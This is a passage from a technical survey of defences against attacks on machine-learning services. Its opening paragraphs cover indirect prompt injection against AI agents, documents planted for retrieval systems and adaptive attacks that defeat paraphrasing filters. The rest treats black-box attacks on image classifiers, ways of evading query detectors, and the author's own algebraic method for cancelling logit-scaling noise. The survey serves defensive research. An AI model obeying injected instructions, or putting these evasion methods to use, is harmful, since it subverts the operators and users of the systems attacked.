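Ordinary requests often need the material that a rewriter removes, such as the instructions in an installation guide that an agent is following. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) measured a similar problem with a simpler filter, which strips out punctuation that attackers could use to disguise data as the system's own formatting. The filter lowered attack success but made the agent much less useful, because web addresses and file paths contain the same characters. Copying such material exactly, as the rewriter in *INFUSE* tries to do, avoids that damage but leaves it uncleaned.

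Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences, including paraphrasing, on agents built on two small open models. Their attacks, designed with full knowledge of the agent and the defence, succeeded in more than half of 100 test cases against every defence. Without defences, the agents had followed the original injected instructions in 56% and 9% of cases, so the second agent was far more vulnerable to adaptive attacks with a defence than to ordinary attacks without one. Zhan and colleagues did not measure how the defences affected ordinary requests.

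*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports a similar result for systems that search a collection of documents before answering. Its attack plants a document that the search will find, and the defence paraphrases the user's question before the search. Paraphrasing usually weakened the attack by less than 10%, and an attacker who expected it matched or exceeded the original success rate. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes the same pattern across language-model defences, where methods that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacker could adapt.

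## Returning only labels or rounded scores

Unlike purification, output restriction can only hinder black-box attackers, who learn everything they know from the answers.

### Attacking through the scores

An attacker who sees scores usually tracks the margin $f(x)$, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. The attacker can't compute the gradient of $f$, but they can estimate it by taking a small step $\mu$ in a random direction $u_i$, seeing how much the margin changes, and repeating this for $m$ directions. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give the usual finite-difference formula:

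$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x+\mu u_i)-f(x)}{\mu}\; u_i .$$

Each direction gets a positive weight if it raises the margin and a negative weight if it lowers it. The attacker then runs PGD, stepping against $\hat{g}$ instead of the true gradient. The estimate is poor because an ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values and each direction tests only one combination of them. With 100 directions, the correlation between the estimate and the true gradient is about 0.03. But the attacker can still lower the margin by taking many steps that are each slightly better than random.

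Random search skips the gradient. The attacker proposes a change $\delta$ and keeps it only if the margin falls:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{cases} x_t + \delta & \text{if } f(x_t+\delta) < f(x_t), \\ x_t & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The best-known example is *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), the gradient-free attack in AutoAttack. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every colour channel by the full budget. Then, at each step, it picks a random square and sets each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit of the budget. The first squares cover 5% of the image, about 50 × 50 pixels on a typical ImageNet photograph, and later ones are smaller.

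The square shape matters because image classifiers begin by applying small square filters, and a solid square fills more of them than scattered pixels do. On an ImageNet classifier (ResNet-50) with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, Square Attack needed 73 queries on average. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of changed pixels at random, the average rose to 339. On VGG-16, the median was one query, so the stripes that the attack starts with were enough to fool the network on at least half of the images.

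*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports results for both kinds of attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier at the same budget. Square Attack succeeded on every image, with an average of 115 queries. An attack based on gradient estimates succeeded on 99.5% of images, with an average of 347 queries.

### Rounding the scores

Suppose a service rounds its scores to two decimal places. The correct class has a score of 0.9034, and moving in a certain direction lowers it by 0.4 per unit of distance. An attacker who takes a step of 0.001 reduces the score to 0.9030. The service returns 0.90 both times, so the estimated slope is zero. With a step of 0.05, the score falls to 0.8834, the service returns 0.88, and the estimate is

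$$\frac{0.88 - 0.90}{0.05} = -0.4 ,$$

which is exactly right. In general, if the service rounds to multiples of $q$, rounding changes the estimated slope by at most $q/\mu$. That is 10 for the small step, far more than the slope itself, but only 0.2 for the large one. Errors in different directions also partly cancel when the attacker averages them.

Larger steps make the gradient estimate less accurate, because the score is close to linear only over short distances. But the attacker can exceed the perturbation budget while probing, since only the final image has to stay within it.

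An attacker can also estimate the slope from small steps by averaging over many starting points, which can be made by adding a little noise to the image. Suppose scores are rounded to two decimal places and a step changes the true score by 0.0004. If the starting score is equally likely to fall anywhere between two rounding thresholds, the step crosses a threshold about 4% of the time. When it does, the returned score jumps by 0.01 and the estimated slope is 25 times too large. The rest of the time the estimate is zero, so the average is correct.

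Rounding hides the most information when the classifier is very confident. If the correct class has a score of 0.99999, the service returns 1.00 until the unrounded score falls below 0.995, so small changes to the image don't affect the returned score. Random search has a similar problem when it changes its smallest squares, which often leaves the rounded margin the same. The usual rule rejects these ties, but an attacker could accept them and continue searching from the changed image.

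Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, write that a defender can "easily" stop score-based attacks by truncating the scores or adding noise. The arithmetic above suggests that this is too optimistic for truncation. If the rounded scores don't help, an attacker can ignore them and use the labels, so rounding can never make an attack harder than returning only labels would.

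### Returning the top few classes

A service with a thousand classes might return scores for only the top five. This doesn't hinder an attacker who will accept any wrong label, because that attacker only needs to track the gap between the scores of the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class, which are the top two classes until the attack succeeds.

Returning only the highest-scoring labels hinders an attacker who wants a particular wrong label, because that label normally won't be on the list. Ilyas and colleagues worked around this by starting from an image that already has the label they want. To get a photograph of a cat classified as a fire engine, they begin with a photograph of a fire engine and alternate two steps. The first moves the image as close to the cat as it can go while "fire engine" stays on the list. The second uses estimated gradients to raise the fire engine's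 score again. They repeat these steps until the image is within the permitted distance of the original cat photograph.

An earlier version of their work, *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017), tested the method on a model that returned only the top 10 of 1,000 ImageNet classes. The method succeeded 95.5% of the time and took 104,342 queries on average. In the final version, the success rate was only slightly lower when the model returned only the top class and its score. They also used the method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returned a varying number of classes with scores that didn't add up to one.

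### Rebuilding a score from labels

A label is a very coarsely rounded score. With two classes, rounding the probability to a whole number gives the label. So the attacker can again add noise and look for where the answer changes.

Ilyas and colleagues added noise. They take an image $x$ that the service already assigns to the target class $t$, send $n$ copies with different random noise $\delta_i$ of size $\mu$, and count how many keep the label:

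$$\hat{S}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\left\{\, i : \text{label}(x+\mu\delta_i) = t \,\right\} .$$

If 90 of 100 copies keep the label, the image is well inside the target class, while if only 55 do, it is near the edge. The share of copies that keep the label changes gradually as the image moves, so it can replace the missing score in the attack above.

Each reading takes $n$ queries and is still imprecise. With 100 copies and a true share of one half, the standard error is five percentage points, so the attacker can't reliably distinguish 50% from 55%. A gradient estimate needs many such readings, which is why the label-only attack took millions of queries.

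### Walking along the decision boundary

Other label-only attacks look for the decision boundary, where the label changes. A small random change there is about equally likely to give either label, so the attacker learns as much from each query as a label can reveal. Far from the boundary, the attacker can already predict the label after almost any small change and learns almost nothing by querying it.

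*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack. It starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves towards the original in small steps. Each step first goes sideways, keeping the same distance from the original, and then slightly closer to it. The attack keeps the step only if the label is still wrong. If the boundary is nearly flat at that scale, about half of the sideways steps should succeed, so the attack shortens them when far fewer do. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, the final perturbations were larger than those of one white-box attack and smaller than those of another.

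The Boundary Attack wastes the queries it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use them to estimate a gradient. Each round has three stages:

1. A binary search between the original and a misclassified image finds the boundary. Every query halves the remaining distance, so ten queries narrow it down to about a thousandth of the starting distance.
2. From the boundary point $x_t$, the attack tries $B$ random directions $u_b$ and combines them into

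$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b ,$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is right. The first round uses 100 directions and later ones use more.

3. The attack jumps in the direction of $\hat{g}$, deeper into the misclassified region, halving the jump if it overshoots. The next binary search then reaches the boundary at a point closer to the original.

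The sum has the same form as the finite-difference estimate, with the sign of each change in place of its size. The table shows the median $\ell_\infty$ perturbation on an ImageNet ResNet-50 after a given number of queries:

| Attack and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack, any wrong label | 0.262 | 0.234 | 0.030 |
| HopSkipJump, any wrong label | 0.057 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
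| Boundary Attack, chosen label | 0.615 | 0.596 | 0.326 |
| HopSkipJump, chosen label | 0.329 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

When any wrong label counted as success, HopSkipJump's perturbations were close to the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 (0.016) after 5,000 queries. The comparison is a little unfair to the Boundary Attack, which was designed for $\ell_2$ distances, but it also needed larger perturbations by that measure (2.71 against HopSkipJump's 0.84 after 20,000 queries). Forcing a chosen label is much harder, and even after 20,000 queries the median perturbation was nearly twice the 0.05 budget that Ilyas and colleagues had used.

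### What labels cost an attacker now

The most efficient recent attacks have dropped gradient estimates and, like Square Attack, change every pixel value by the same amount. The only question left is which values to raise and which to lower. RayS writes this pattern as a list $d$ of plus and minus signs and measures the distance to the boundary in that direction:

$$r(d) = \min\{\, r > 0 : \text{label}(x + r d) \ne y \,\} ,$$

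where $y$ is the correct label. It then flips the signs of whole blocks of values, beginning with large ones, and keeps a flip if $r(d)$ gets smaller. Measuring $r(d)$ takes a binary search each time. ADBA saves queries by flipping two blocks separately and asking only which of the two patterns is closer to the boundary.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improves the starting pattern. Its attack, DPAttack, generates noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the photograph, because there is evidence that classifiers tend to be sensitive to the frequencies in which natural images vary most. Before any refinement, this pattern reached the boundary at a median distance of 0.069, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise. DPAttack then flips whole patches of equal sign, so it doesn't break up a pattern that already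 works.

These are the results for any wrong label on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05:

| Attack | What it reads | Attack success rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | Scores | 100% | 73 | 11 |
| RayS | Labels | 100% | 522 | 263 |
| ADBA | Labels | 100% | 249 | 102 |
| DPAttack | Labels | 100% | 180 | 39 |

In 2018, withholding scores made an attack require over 200 times as many queries. Here, it multiplies the average number of queries by about 2.5 and the median by 3.5. At Clarifai's 2018 price, 180 queries would cost 43 cents.

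The label-only figures come from 200 images, and the comparison with older attacks is less reliable. Liu and colleagues report that HopSkipJump succeeded on only 21% of images within 5,000 queries. But its inventors reported a median perturbation of 0.017 after the same number of queries, which implies that it succeeded on more than half. Liu and colleagues may therefore have tested it with unsuitable settings.

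DPAttack also worked on four commercial image-labelling services, with 75% to 100% success and about 20 queries per image. These results may exaggerate the damage, because such services choose from thousands of overlapping labels and the top label can change without becoming badly wrong. On ImageNet too, an attack counts as successful if it makes the model mistake one breed of dog for another.

Label-only attacks have become more efficient for attackers who will accept any wrong label, but withholding scores probably remains a bigger obstacle to those who need a particular one. Researchers are still working on these targeted attacks. *GuidedRay* (2026), for example, presents a label-only attack that uses reference images of the target class and no auxiliary model.

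Making the classifier itself more robust slows down label-only attacks much more. Within 1,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% of images against the ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 48.5% against an adversarially trained ImageNet network.

### Attacks that need few answers or none

An attacker can also train their own model, called a substitute, and run a white-box attack on it. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another trained for the same task. The attacker may then need only one query to the real service, to submit the finished image. Rounding or withholding scores has no effect on this attack.

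The difficulty for the attacker is getting a good substitute model. With data similar to the service's training data, the attacker can train one without querying the service. Papernot and colleagues (2017) removed the need for such data by generating synthetic images, querying the service for labels, and training the substitute on the results. Brendel and colleagues pointed out at the time that this worked on simple data such as MNIST, but that nobody had shown it worked on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Today an attacker can often download a suitable model instead.

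Transfer rates depend heavily on the models and the attacker's goal. Brendel and colleagues cite rates of up to 100% in certain scenarios for images that fool several substitutes at once. Transfer is less reliable when the attacker wants a specific label. Liu and colleagues also note that attacks guided by a substitute become much less effective when its architecture or training data differ from the target's. Rates can be high between similar systems. Images that Wang, Zheng and colleagues made against one diffusion purifier worked 91% of the time against another.

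A substitute can also supply the starting direction for a query attack. This makes detection harder, because the attacker sends fewer queries.

### Watching for repeated queries

Query attacks send many versions of the same image, which ordinary users rarely do. A service can look for this pattern and close the account or refuse to answer. Early detectors compared queries only within each account, so an attacker could avoid detection by spreading queries across several accounts.

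Blacklight compares queries across all accounts. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, cuts the image into short segments and stores a hash of each one, a short code that is identical for identical segments. Rounding removes most small perturbations, so two versions of one photograph share many hashes. Blacklight flags a new query if it shares more than a set number of hashes with an earlier one. Liu and colleagues tested it with a limit of 100 queries per image. It caught five earlier label-only attacks every time and a sixth 95% of the time, after an average of 2 to 11 queries.

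An attacker can respond by making the queries less alike. When Liu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to DPAttack's queries, Blacklight's detection rate fell from 76.5% to zero. The attack success rate rose from 24.5% to 43%, because they had counted every detected attack as a failure. OARS, a more general adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues (2023), adds random changes to the queries of existing attacks and uses the detector's reactions to learn how different the queries have to be. A service that openly refuses suspicious queries therefore gives the attacker more information.

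The operator can make the detector more sensitive, but it will then flag more honest users, such as those sending nearly identical consecutive frames from a security camera. On sequences that mixed honest and malicious queries, Lee and colleagues measured a false-positive rate of 0.42 for an existing detector. Their own detector reduced it to 0.06 by adding a second test, which checks for a pattern in the model's scores over time. Attacks produce this pattern, unlike camera frames, because each query in an attack depends on the answers to earlier ones. The service can run this test even if it returns only labels, because it still computes the scores internally.

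Lee and colleagues report that the detector found every attack in their main tests, which included Square Attack and HopSkipJump, and that it withstood OARS. But a false-positive rate of 0.06 is still high for a service where attacks are rare. If one in 1,000 of the sequences it checks is an attack, the detector will raise about 60 false alarms for every real attack. It also needs a sequence long enough to show a pattern, and an attack that takes 20 queries may be too short.

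Newer detectors such as Query Provenance Analysis (2025) also use the history of queries. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, observe that such detection pushes attackers to use fewer queries, even if each one takes longer to plan. Recent label-only attacks were already using fewer and fewer queries. Detection based on query history doesn't work against a transfer attack that sends a single image.

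### What honest users lose

Many users need to know how sure the model is. A clinic might accept confident results automatically and send the rest to a doctor. With labels alone, it couldn't tell a result at 51% from one at 99%. Dashtbani and colleagues say that medical decisions depend on confidence, and so does detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a small gap between the top two scores can indicate that an image is unlike anything in the training data. Users also need scores to choose their own balance between false alarms and misses, or to combine several models.

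Rounding scores to two decimal places barely affects these users, but it does little to stop an attacker. A service could instead return a label with a rough grade, such as "high" or "low" confidence. That would be enough for the clinic, but it would also give the attacker a second boundary to follow, between the two grades, which they would reach before the label changes.

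## Adding random noise to queries and answers

A service can also return full scores with a little random noise added. An attacker who compares two answers needs to know whether a score rose or fell, and the difference is often small enough for the noise to hide. Honest users mostly send images that the model classifies confidently, so the noise rarely changes the label.

### Noise in the input

The simplest version adds fresh Gaussian noise to every query before the model classifies it:

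$$f_{\text{noisy}}(x) = f(x + \nu v), \qquad v \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) .$$

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) and *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) both studied this defence. Byun and colleagues call it Small Noise Defense and mostly use $\nu = 0.01$, or about 2.5 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The defence runs the model on a single noisy copy of each input, while randomised smoothing adds at least 25 times as much noise and takes a vote over many copies.

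With noise of 0.01, a ResNet-50's accuracy on clean ImageNet images fell from 76.13% to 75.47%, and a smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.34% to 90.57%. Doubling the noise lowered these accuracies to 73.91% and 87.56%.

Byun and colleagues ran six attacks on ImageNet with up to 20,000 queries per image. Adding noise of 0.01 to the inputs cut the average attack success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%. The noise also disrupts the three attacks that use only predicted labels, because they work close to the decision boundary, where a tiny change to the input can change the label. On CIFAR-10, the noise changed the label for about 25% of the queries sent by label-only attacks, but for only 2.1% of clean images.

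### How many queries see through the noise

Suppose that a step changes the true score by $s$, and that each answer carries independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two answers is then $s$ plus noise with standard deviation $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. If the attacker repeats the pair $N$ times and averages the differences, the signal-to-noise ratio is

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\,\sqrt{N} ,$$

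and signal and noise are level when

$$N = \frac{2\sigma^2}{s^2} .$$

If the step changes the score by 0.01 and the noise is 0.05, an attacker has to average 50 pairs, or 100 queries, to find the right direction 84% of the time. With a single pair, the attacker would find it only 56% of the time. The noise figure is realistic, since Byun and colleagues measured noise of 0.04 in the margin on CIFAR-10 with input noise of 0.01.

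Attackers who estimate gradients don't have to repeat queries to average out the noise, because they already average over many random directions. A query in a new direction reduces the noise about as well as a repeated one, and also provides new information about the gradient. Noise disrupts random search more easily because the search keeps or rejects each change right after testing it. If it stores the lowest margin seen so far, one reading that noise made too low can cause it to reject real improvements for a long time.

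### The defender's noise and the attacker's step

With input noise, both $s$ and $\sigma$ depend on how steep the score is. If the gradient has length $\|\nabla f\|$, a random Gaussian step of size $\mu$ typically changes the score by about $\mu\|\nabla f\|$, while the defender's noise changes it by about $\nu\|\nabla f\|$. The steepness cancels, and the number of pairs becomes

$$N \approx \frac{2\nu^2}{\mu^2} .$$

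Against noise of 0.01, an attacker who takes steps of 0.001 needs about 200 pairs per direction, and one who takes steps of 0.01 needs two. The same ratio of noise to step size appears in a proof by Qin and colleagues, where the upper limit on the number of queries the attack needs grows with $(\nu/\mu + 0.71)^2$. Because this is only an upper limit, it doesn't guarantee that any attack will be slow.

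Their experiments support the importance of the ratio. NES, the gradient-estimating attack that Ilyas and colleagues used, almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when its step and the defender's noise were both 0.01. But longer steps also make the gradient estimate less accurate. On ImageNet, increasing the step from 0.01 to 0.05 raised the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

Noise of 0.01 is small compared with the steps Square Attack takes. With a budget of 0.05, the attack can move the pixel values across a whole square from one limit to the other at once, changing each by 0.1.

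More noise would help if the network could tolerate it. After Qin and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on noisy images, it had 71.15% clean accuracy with noise of 0.05, compared with 74.90% for the original network without noise. Adversarially trained networks also tolerate noise well. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack failed on 49.9% of images against one such network, and on 73.0% when the service also added noise of 0.05. Both options require retraining the model, which these defences were supposed to avoid.

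### Giving the same input the same noise

Deriving the noise from the image and a secret key would stop an attacker from averaging over identical queries. But, as with purifiers, a tiny change to one pixel value produces new noise. That change hardly alters the true score, so the attacker can still average over near-copies. Gradients are also no harder to estimate than under fresh noise, because the attacker already queries a different input for each direction.

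The service could round the image before deriving the noise, so that nearly identical images get the same noise. If the service adds this noise to the scores, it would cancel when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If the service adds it to the input, the attacker would be comparing two images shifted slightly by the same noise, which is almost as useful as comparing the originals.

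Repeated noise also helps an attacker who succeeds by chance, because if the service mislabels an image once, it will mislabel that image every time. With fresh input noise that causes an error in, say, one draw out of ten, the attacker has to keep submitting the image to get another error.

### Noise inside the network

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, add the noise to the network's internal features instead. They split the network into a first part $h$ and a second part $g$, and compute

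$$f_{\text{noisy}}(x) = g\left(h(x) + \nu v\right) .$$

The steepness no longer cancels, because the noise and the attacker's step enter at different places. The ratio of noise to signal in one comparison becomes

$$r = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\nu\,\|\nabla_h f\|}{\mu\,\|\nabla_x f\|} ,$$

where $\nabla_h f$ is the gradient with respect to the features and $\nabla_x f$ the gradient with respect to the pixels. If the network is roughly linear over these distances, a random search makes the wrong decision with probability

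$$P = \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan r .$$

This is 25% when noise and signal are equal and can never exceed 50%, so adding more noise eventually stops helping.

Adding noise at a hidden layer helps the defender if it disrupts the attacker's comparisons more than it risks changing the label. Nguyen and colleagues found that deeper layers were often better for this, and compared this feature noise with input noise at equal clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, either kind of noise reduced a VGG-19's clean accuracy from 96.3% to 94.9%. After 10,000 queries of Square Attack, its robust accuracy was 58.4% with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise. The difference was much smaller for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with 41.5% for feature noise and 39.8% for input noise. Input noise was better against SignFlip, a label-only attack, giving the VGG-19 86.0% robust accuracy compared with 76.5% for feature noise.

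Operators also have to tune the noise for each network. Dashtbani and colleagues needed standard deviations from 0.35 to 3.0 for four networks, and the defence still lowered one network's clean accuracy by three points.

### Noise in the scores

Adding noise to the model's output scores is even simpler. In *Mitigating Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Output Noise Perturbation*, Aithal and Li (2021) have the model return $F(x) + v$, where $F(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $v$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Accuracy on clean inputs hardly changed for $\sigma$ up to 0.02.

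They estimate that noise of 0.01 could force an attacker to send as many as $10^{15}$ queries. The estimate depends on the step being tiny. On ImageNet, they assume a step of 0.00001, which changes the target class's probability by 0.00000005 on average. The formula for $N$ then gives 80 billion pairs. If the score stayed roughly linear, a step 1,000 times longer would make the change about 1,000 times larger, and 80,000 pairs would be enough.

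In one set of tests, adding noise of 0.01 to the answers reduced the success rate of the NES attack on ImageNet from 100% to 2% when it aimed for a particular wrong label. However, the attacks ran with default settings, which were not chosen to overcome noise. An attack that also used a substitute model and accepted any wrong label still succeeded on 36% of images, down from 98%. Byun and colleagues found the same weakness in input noise, against which one attack of this kind still succeeded on every image.

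Aithal and Li (2022), in *Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, add noise only when the model is unsure:

$$F_{\text{returned}}(x) = \begin{cases} F(x) & \text{if } \max_k F_k(x) > \theta, \\ F(x) + v & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Clean images rarely have a top score below the threshold $\theta$, and the model often gets those images wrong anyway. With $\theta = 0.3$ and noise of 0.1, clean accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, depending on the network. Adding the noise to every answer lowered it by up to five points.

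The main tests used targeted attacks, which are meant to produce a particular label. On 100 ImageNet images, the defence reduced the success rate of NES from 100% to 8%, and that of three other score-based attacks to 2% or less. A targeted attack has to lower the original class's score and raise the target's from near zero, and in the process it can reach images for which no class has a high score.

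An attacker who accepts any wrong label may never reach an image whose top score is below the threshold of 0.3. If a photograph changes from "cat" to "dog" and no other class has a noticeable score, both classes score about 50% at the boundary. The top score never falls below 0.3, so the service returns exact scores throughout. Raising the threshold $\theta$ would prevent this, but values above 0.6 lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by nearly five points.

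### Scaling every score by one random factor

None of these methods guarantees that the top label stays the same, unless the service checks for this and corrects the scores. Random Logit Scaling, the 2026 defence of Dashtbani and colleagues, does guarantee it. Logits are the numbers a network computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. For every query, the service draws one random factor $m$ and multiplies all the logits by it:

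$$z'_k = m\, z_k, \qquad m \sim \text{Uniform}(a, b), \quad a > 0 .$$

Multiplying the class scores by a random positive factor $m$ preserves the order of the classes, so clean accuracy doesn't change. But the margin between the top two classes varies from query to query. A small $m$ makes the attacker think a useless step has worked, and a large $m$ hides a useful step.

The confidence scores become less accurate instead. If the model puts an image at 60% cat and 40% dog, the service reports 55% cat with $m = 0.5$ and 98% with $m = 10$. On CIFAR-10, the average calibration error, which measures how far reported confidence is from actual accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with factors between 0.5 and 10, and to 4.5% with factors up to 1,000. The increase would probably be larger on harder data, because most CIFAR-10 images already get a confidence near 100%.

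Dashtbani and colleagues compared their defence with the others on 1,000 images per dataset, allowing 10,000 queries and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05. The table gives attack success rates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet:

| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (CIFAR-10 / ImageNet) | Square Attack, CIFAR-10 | Square Attack, ImageNet | NES, CIFAR-10 | NES, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
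| None | – | 100% | 100% | 99.48% | 99.34% |
| Input noise, 0.01 | 0.78 / 0.9 points | 89.84% | 85.89% | 96.31% | 97.02% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 3.44 / 2.1 points | 79.02% | 75.45% | 88.42% | 83.75% |
| Feature noise | 0.64 / 0.2 points | 70.94% | 77.52% | 84.90% | 79.63% |
| Output noise | 0.44 / 2.2 points | 66.19% | 87.78% | 87.41% | 78.42% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | None | 59.85% | 59.55% | 79.36% | 57.82% |
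| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | None | 43.05% | 48.52% | 73.03% | 56.88% |

The output noise in this comparison represents Boundary Defense, but Dashtbani and colleagues describe it as noise on the logits and give no confidence threshold, so it may differ from the version that Aithal and Li tested.

Logit scaling did best in every column, and many of the attacks that still succeeded may not have needed the scores. Square Attack starts by adding stripes to the image, which fool the model on many images whatever scores the service returns. Against the widest scaling on ImageNet, its successes took only 14 queries on average, so scaling seems to have stopped most of the progress the attack normally makes after the stripes.

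### Averaging the answers

The obvious adaptive attack sends each image several times and averages the answers, which is EOT applied to queries. Dashtbani and colleagues added it to Square Attack on CIFAR-10. These are the success rates with different numbers of queries per step:

| Defence | 1 query | 10 queries | 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise, 0.01 | 56.76% | 82.70% | 96.97% |
| Input noise, 0.02 | 57.01% | 74.17% | 94.94% |
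| Feature noise | 58.90% | 71.59% | 84.89% |
| Output noise | 56.51% | 69.91% | 87.18% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.48% | 55.48% | 62.45% |
| Logit scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.34% | 42.53% | 75.73% |

The last column, from an appendix, shows that averaging works against the widest scaling, though it appears to have almost no effect with ten queries per step. The paper doesn't explain the jump from 42.53% to 75.73%. The 25-query test used a different number of images and perhaps other settings.

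The first two columns differ in the number of queries allowed as well as in averaging. Both attacks ran for up to 1,000 steps, so the one with ten queries per step could send ten times as many queries. In the main comparison, the plain attack could also send 10,000 queries. It succeeded on 89.84% of images against input noise of 0.01 and on 43.05% against the widest scaling, both slightly higher than the rates for the averaged attack with ten queries per step.

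Averaging helped random search more clearly in other experiments that held the number of queries fixed. Nguyen and colleagues gave Square Attack 10,000 queries against the VGG-19. Averaging ten answers per step lowered robust accuracy from 27.1% to 3.2% with input noise and from 58.4% to 23.1% with feature noise. Qin and colleagues found that averaging ten answers raised Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet from 64.7% to 82.9% against input noise of 0.02. Averaging slightly lowered the success rate of NES, from 23.8% to 21.9%, as one would expect of an attack that already averages over directions.

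NES benefits more from a better step. When Qin and colleagues tuned both the step and the number of repeats, NES succeeded on 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 75.5% of ImageNet images against noise of 0.02. Square Attack succeeded on about 88% and 90%, respectively. Input noise alone is therefore a weak defence against an attacker who expects it.

Byun and colleagues point out that averaging can't recover the noise-free score, because a network is not linear. For example, if the score were the sum of the squared inputs, the average over noisy copies would be too high no matter how many copies the attacker used. But the attacker doesn't need the noise-free score. The service classifies noisy copies too, so the attacker wants an image that fools the model on average over the noise.

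Averaging out the noise takes more queries when the attacker sees only labels. In Byun and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump succeeded on 22.7% of images within 10,000 queries against noise of 0.01. When the attacker queried each input 20 times and used the most common label, the success rate rose to 46.6%, but the attack used 200,000 queries. With 200,000 queries and no repeated queries per input, it succeeded on 31.0%.

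### Cancelling the random factor

Averaging logits is an inefficient way to attack logit scaling. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, the standard deviation of $m$ is 58% of its mean, so the returned margin also varies by 58%. If a step changes the true margin by 1%, the formula for $N$ gives about 6,700 pairs. With factors between 0.5 and 10, it gives about 5,500. This is why ten queries per step achieve so little.

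But every logit in an answer has the same factor, so an attacker can remove it without averaging. Let $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ be the three highest logits, in order. Then

$$\frac{m z_1 - m z_2}{m z_1 - m z_3} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3} .$$

Suppose the logits are 9, 6 and 2. With $m = 0.7$, the service returns 6.3, 4.2 and 1.4, and the ratio is (6.3 − 4.2)/(6.3 − 1.4), or 0.43. With $m = 400$, it returns 3,600, 2,400 and 800, and the ratio is again 0.43. The ratio reaches zero exactly when the top two classes tie, so random search could minimise it instead of the margin. Croce and Hein built a loss of this form into AutoAttack so that the scale of the scores wouldn't matter.

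Dashtbani and colleagues don't report trying such an attack. They devised an attack called Pendulum against a rival defence, but tested their own only with averaging. The cancellation therefore rests on algebra rather than measurement. In their stated threat model, however, the service returns the scaled logits, so the algebra is exact apart from tiny rounding errors. Square Attack should then do about as well as it does with no defence, provided that the ratio guides it as well as the margin does.

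The closest published evidence on logit scaling concerns noise proportional to the scores. Aithal and Li added a tenth of each score to itself, plus a tiny amount of independent noise. AutoZOOM, a gradient-estimating attack that uses the ratio of two scores, still succeeded on 84.89% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 99.89% without the defence. They attribute even this drop to the independent noise. Their multiplier was fixed, but logit scaling draws a new one each time.

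### When scaling leaves only the label

A service that returns probabilities gives the attacker almost the same information, because the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities is the difference between the scaled logits:

$$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = m\,(z_i - z_j) .$$

The attacker needs at least three classes, because two classes give only one difference and nothing to divide it by. The probabilities must also be large enough not to round to zero. In the example above, the third class's probability is about $e^{-7m}$. Single-precision arithmetic rounds anything below about $e^{-103}$ to zero, so this probability is lost once $m$ exceeds about 15.

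Every answer contains enough information to compute the ratio if the factors go up to 10, but only about one in 70 does if they go up to 1,000. The others report 1 for the top class, 0 for the third, and usually 0 for the second. An attacker could discard these answers and keep querying until a usable one arrives. A service that rounds to a few decimal places would destroy the ratio much more often, even if the factors only go up to 10.

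At that point, the service is in effect returning only labels. Even the image scored 60% cat and 40% dog would get a reported confidence of at least 99.99% in 98% of answers. Honest users would lose the same information as if the service withheld the scores, and they would also get a misleading number.

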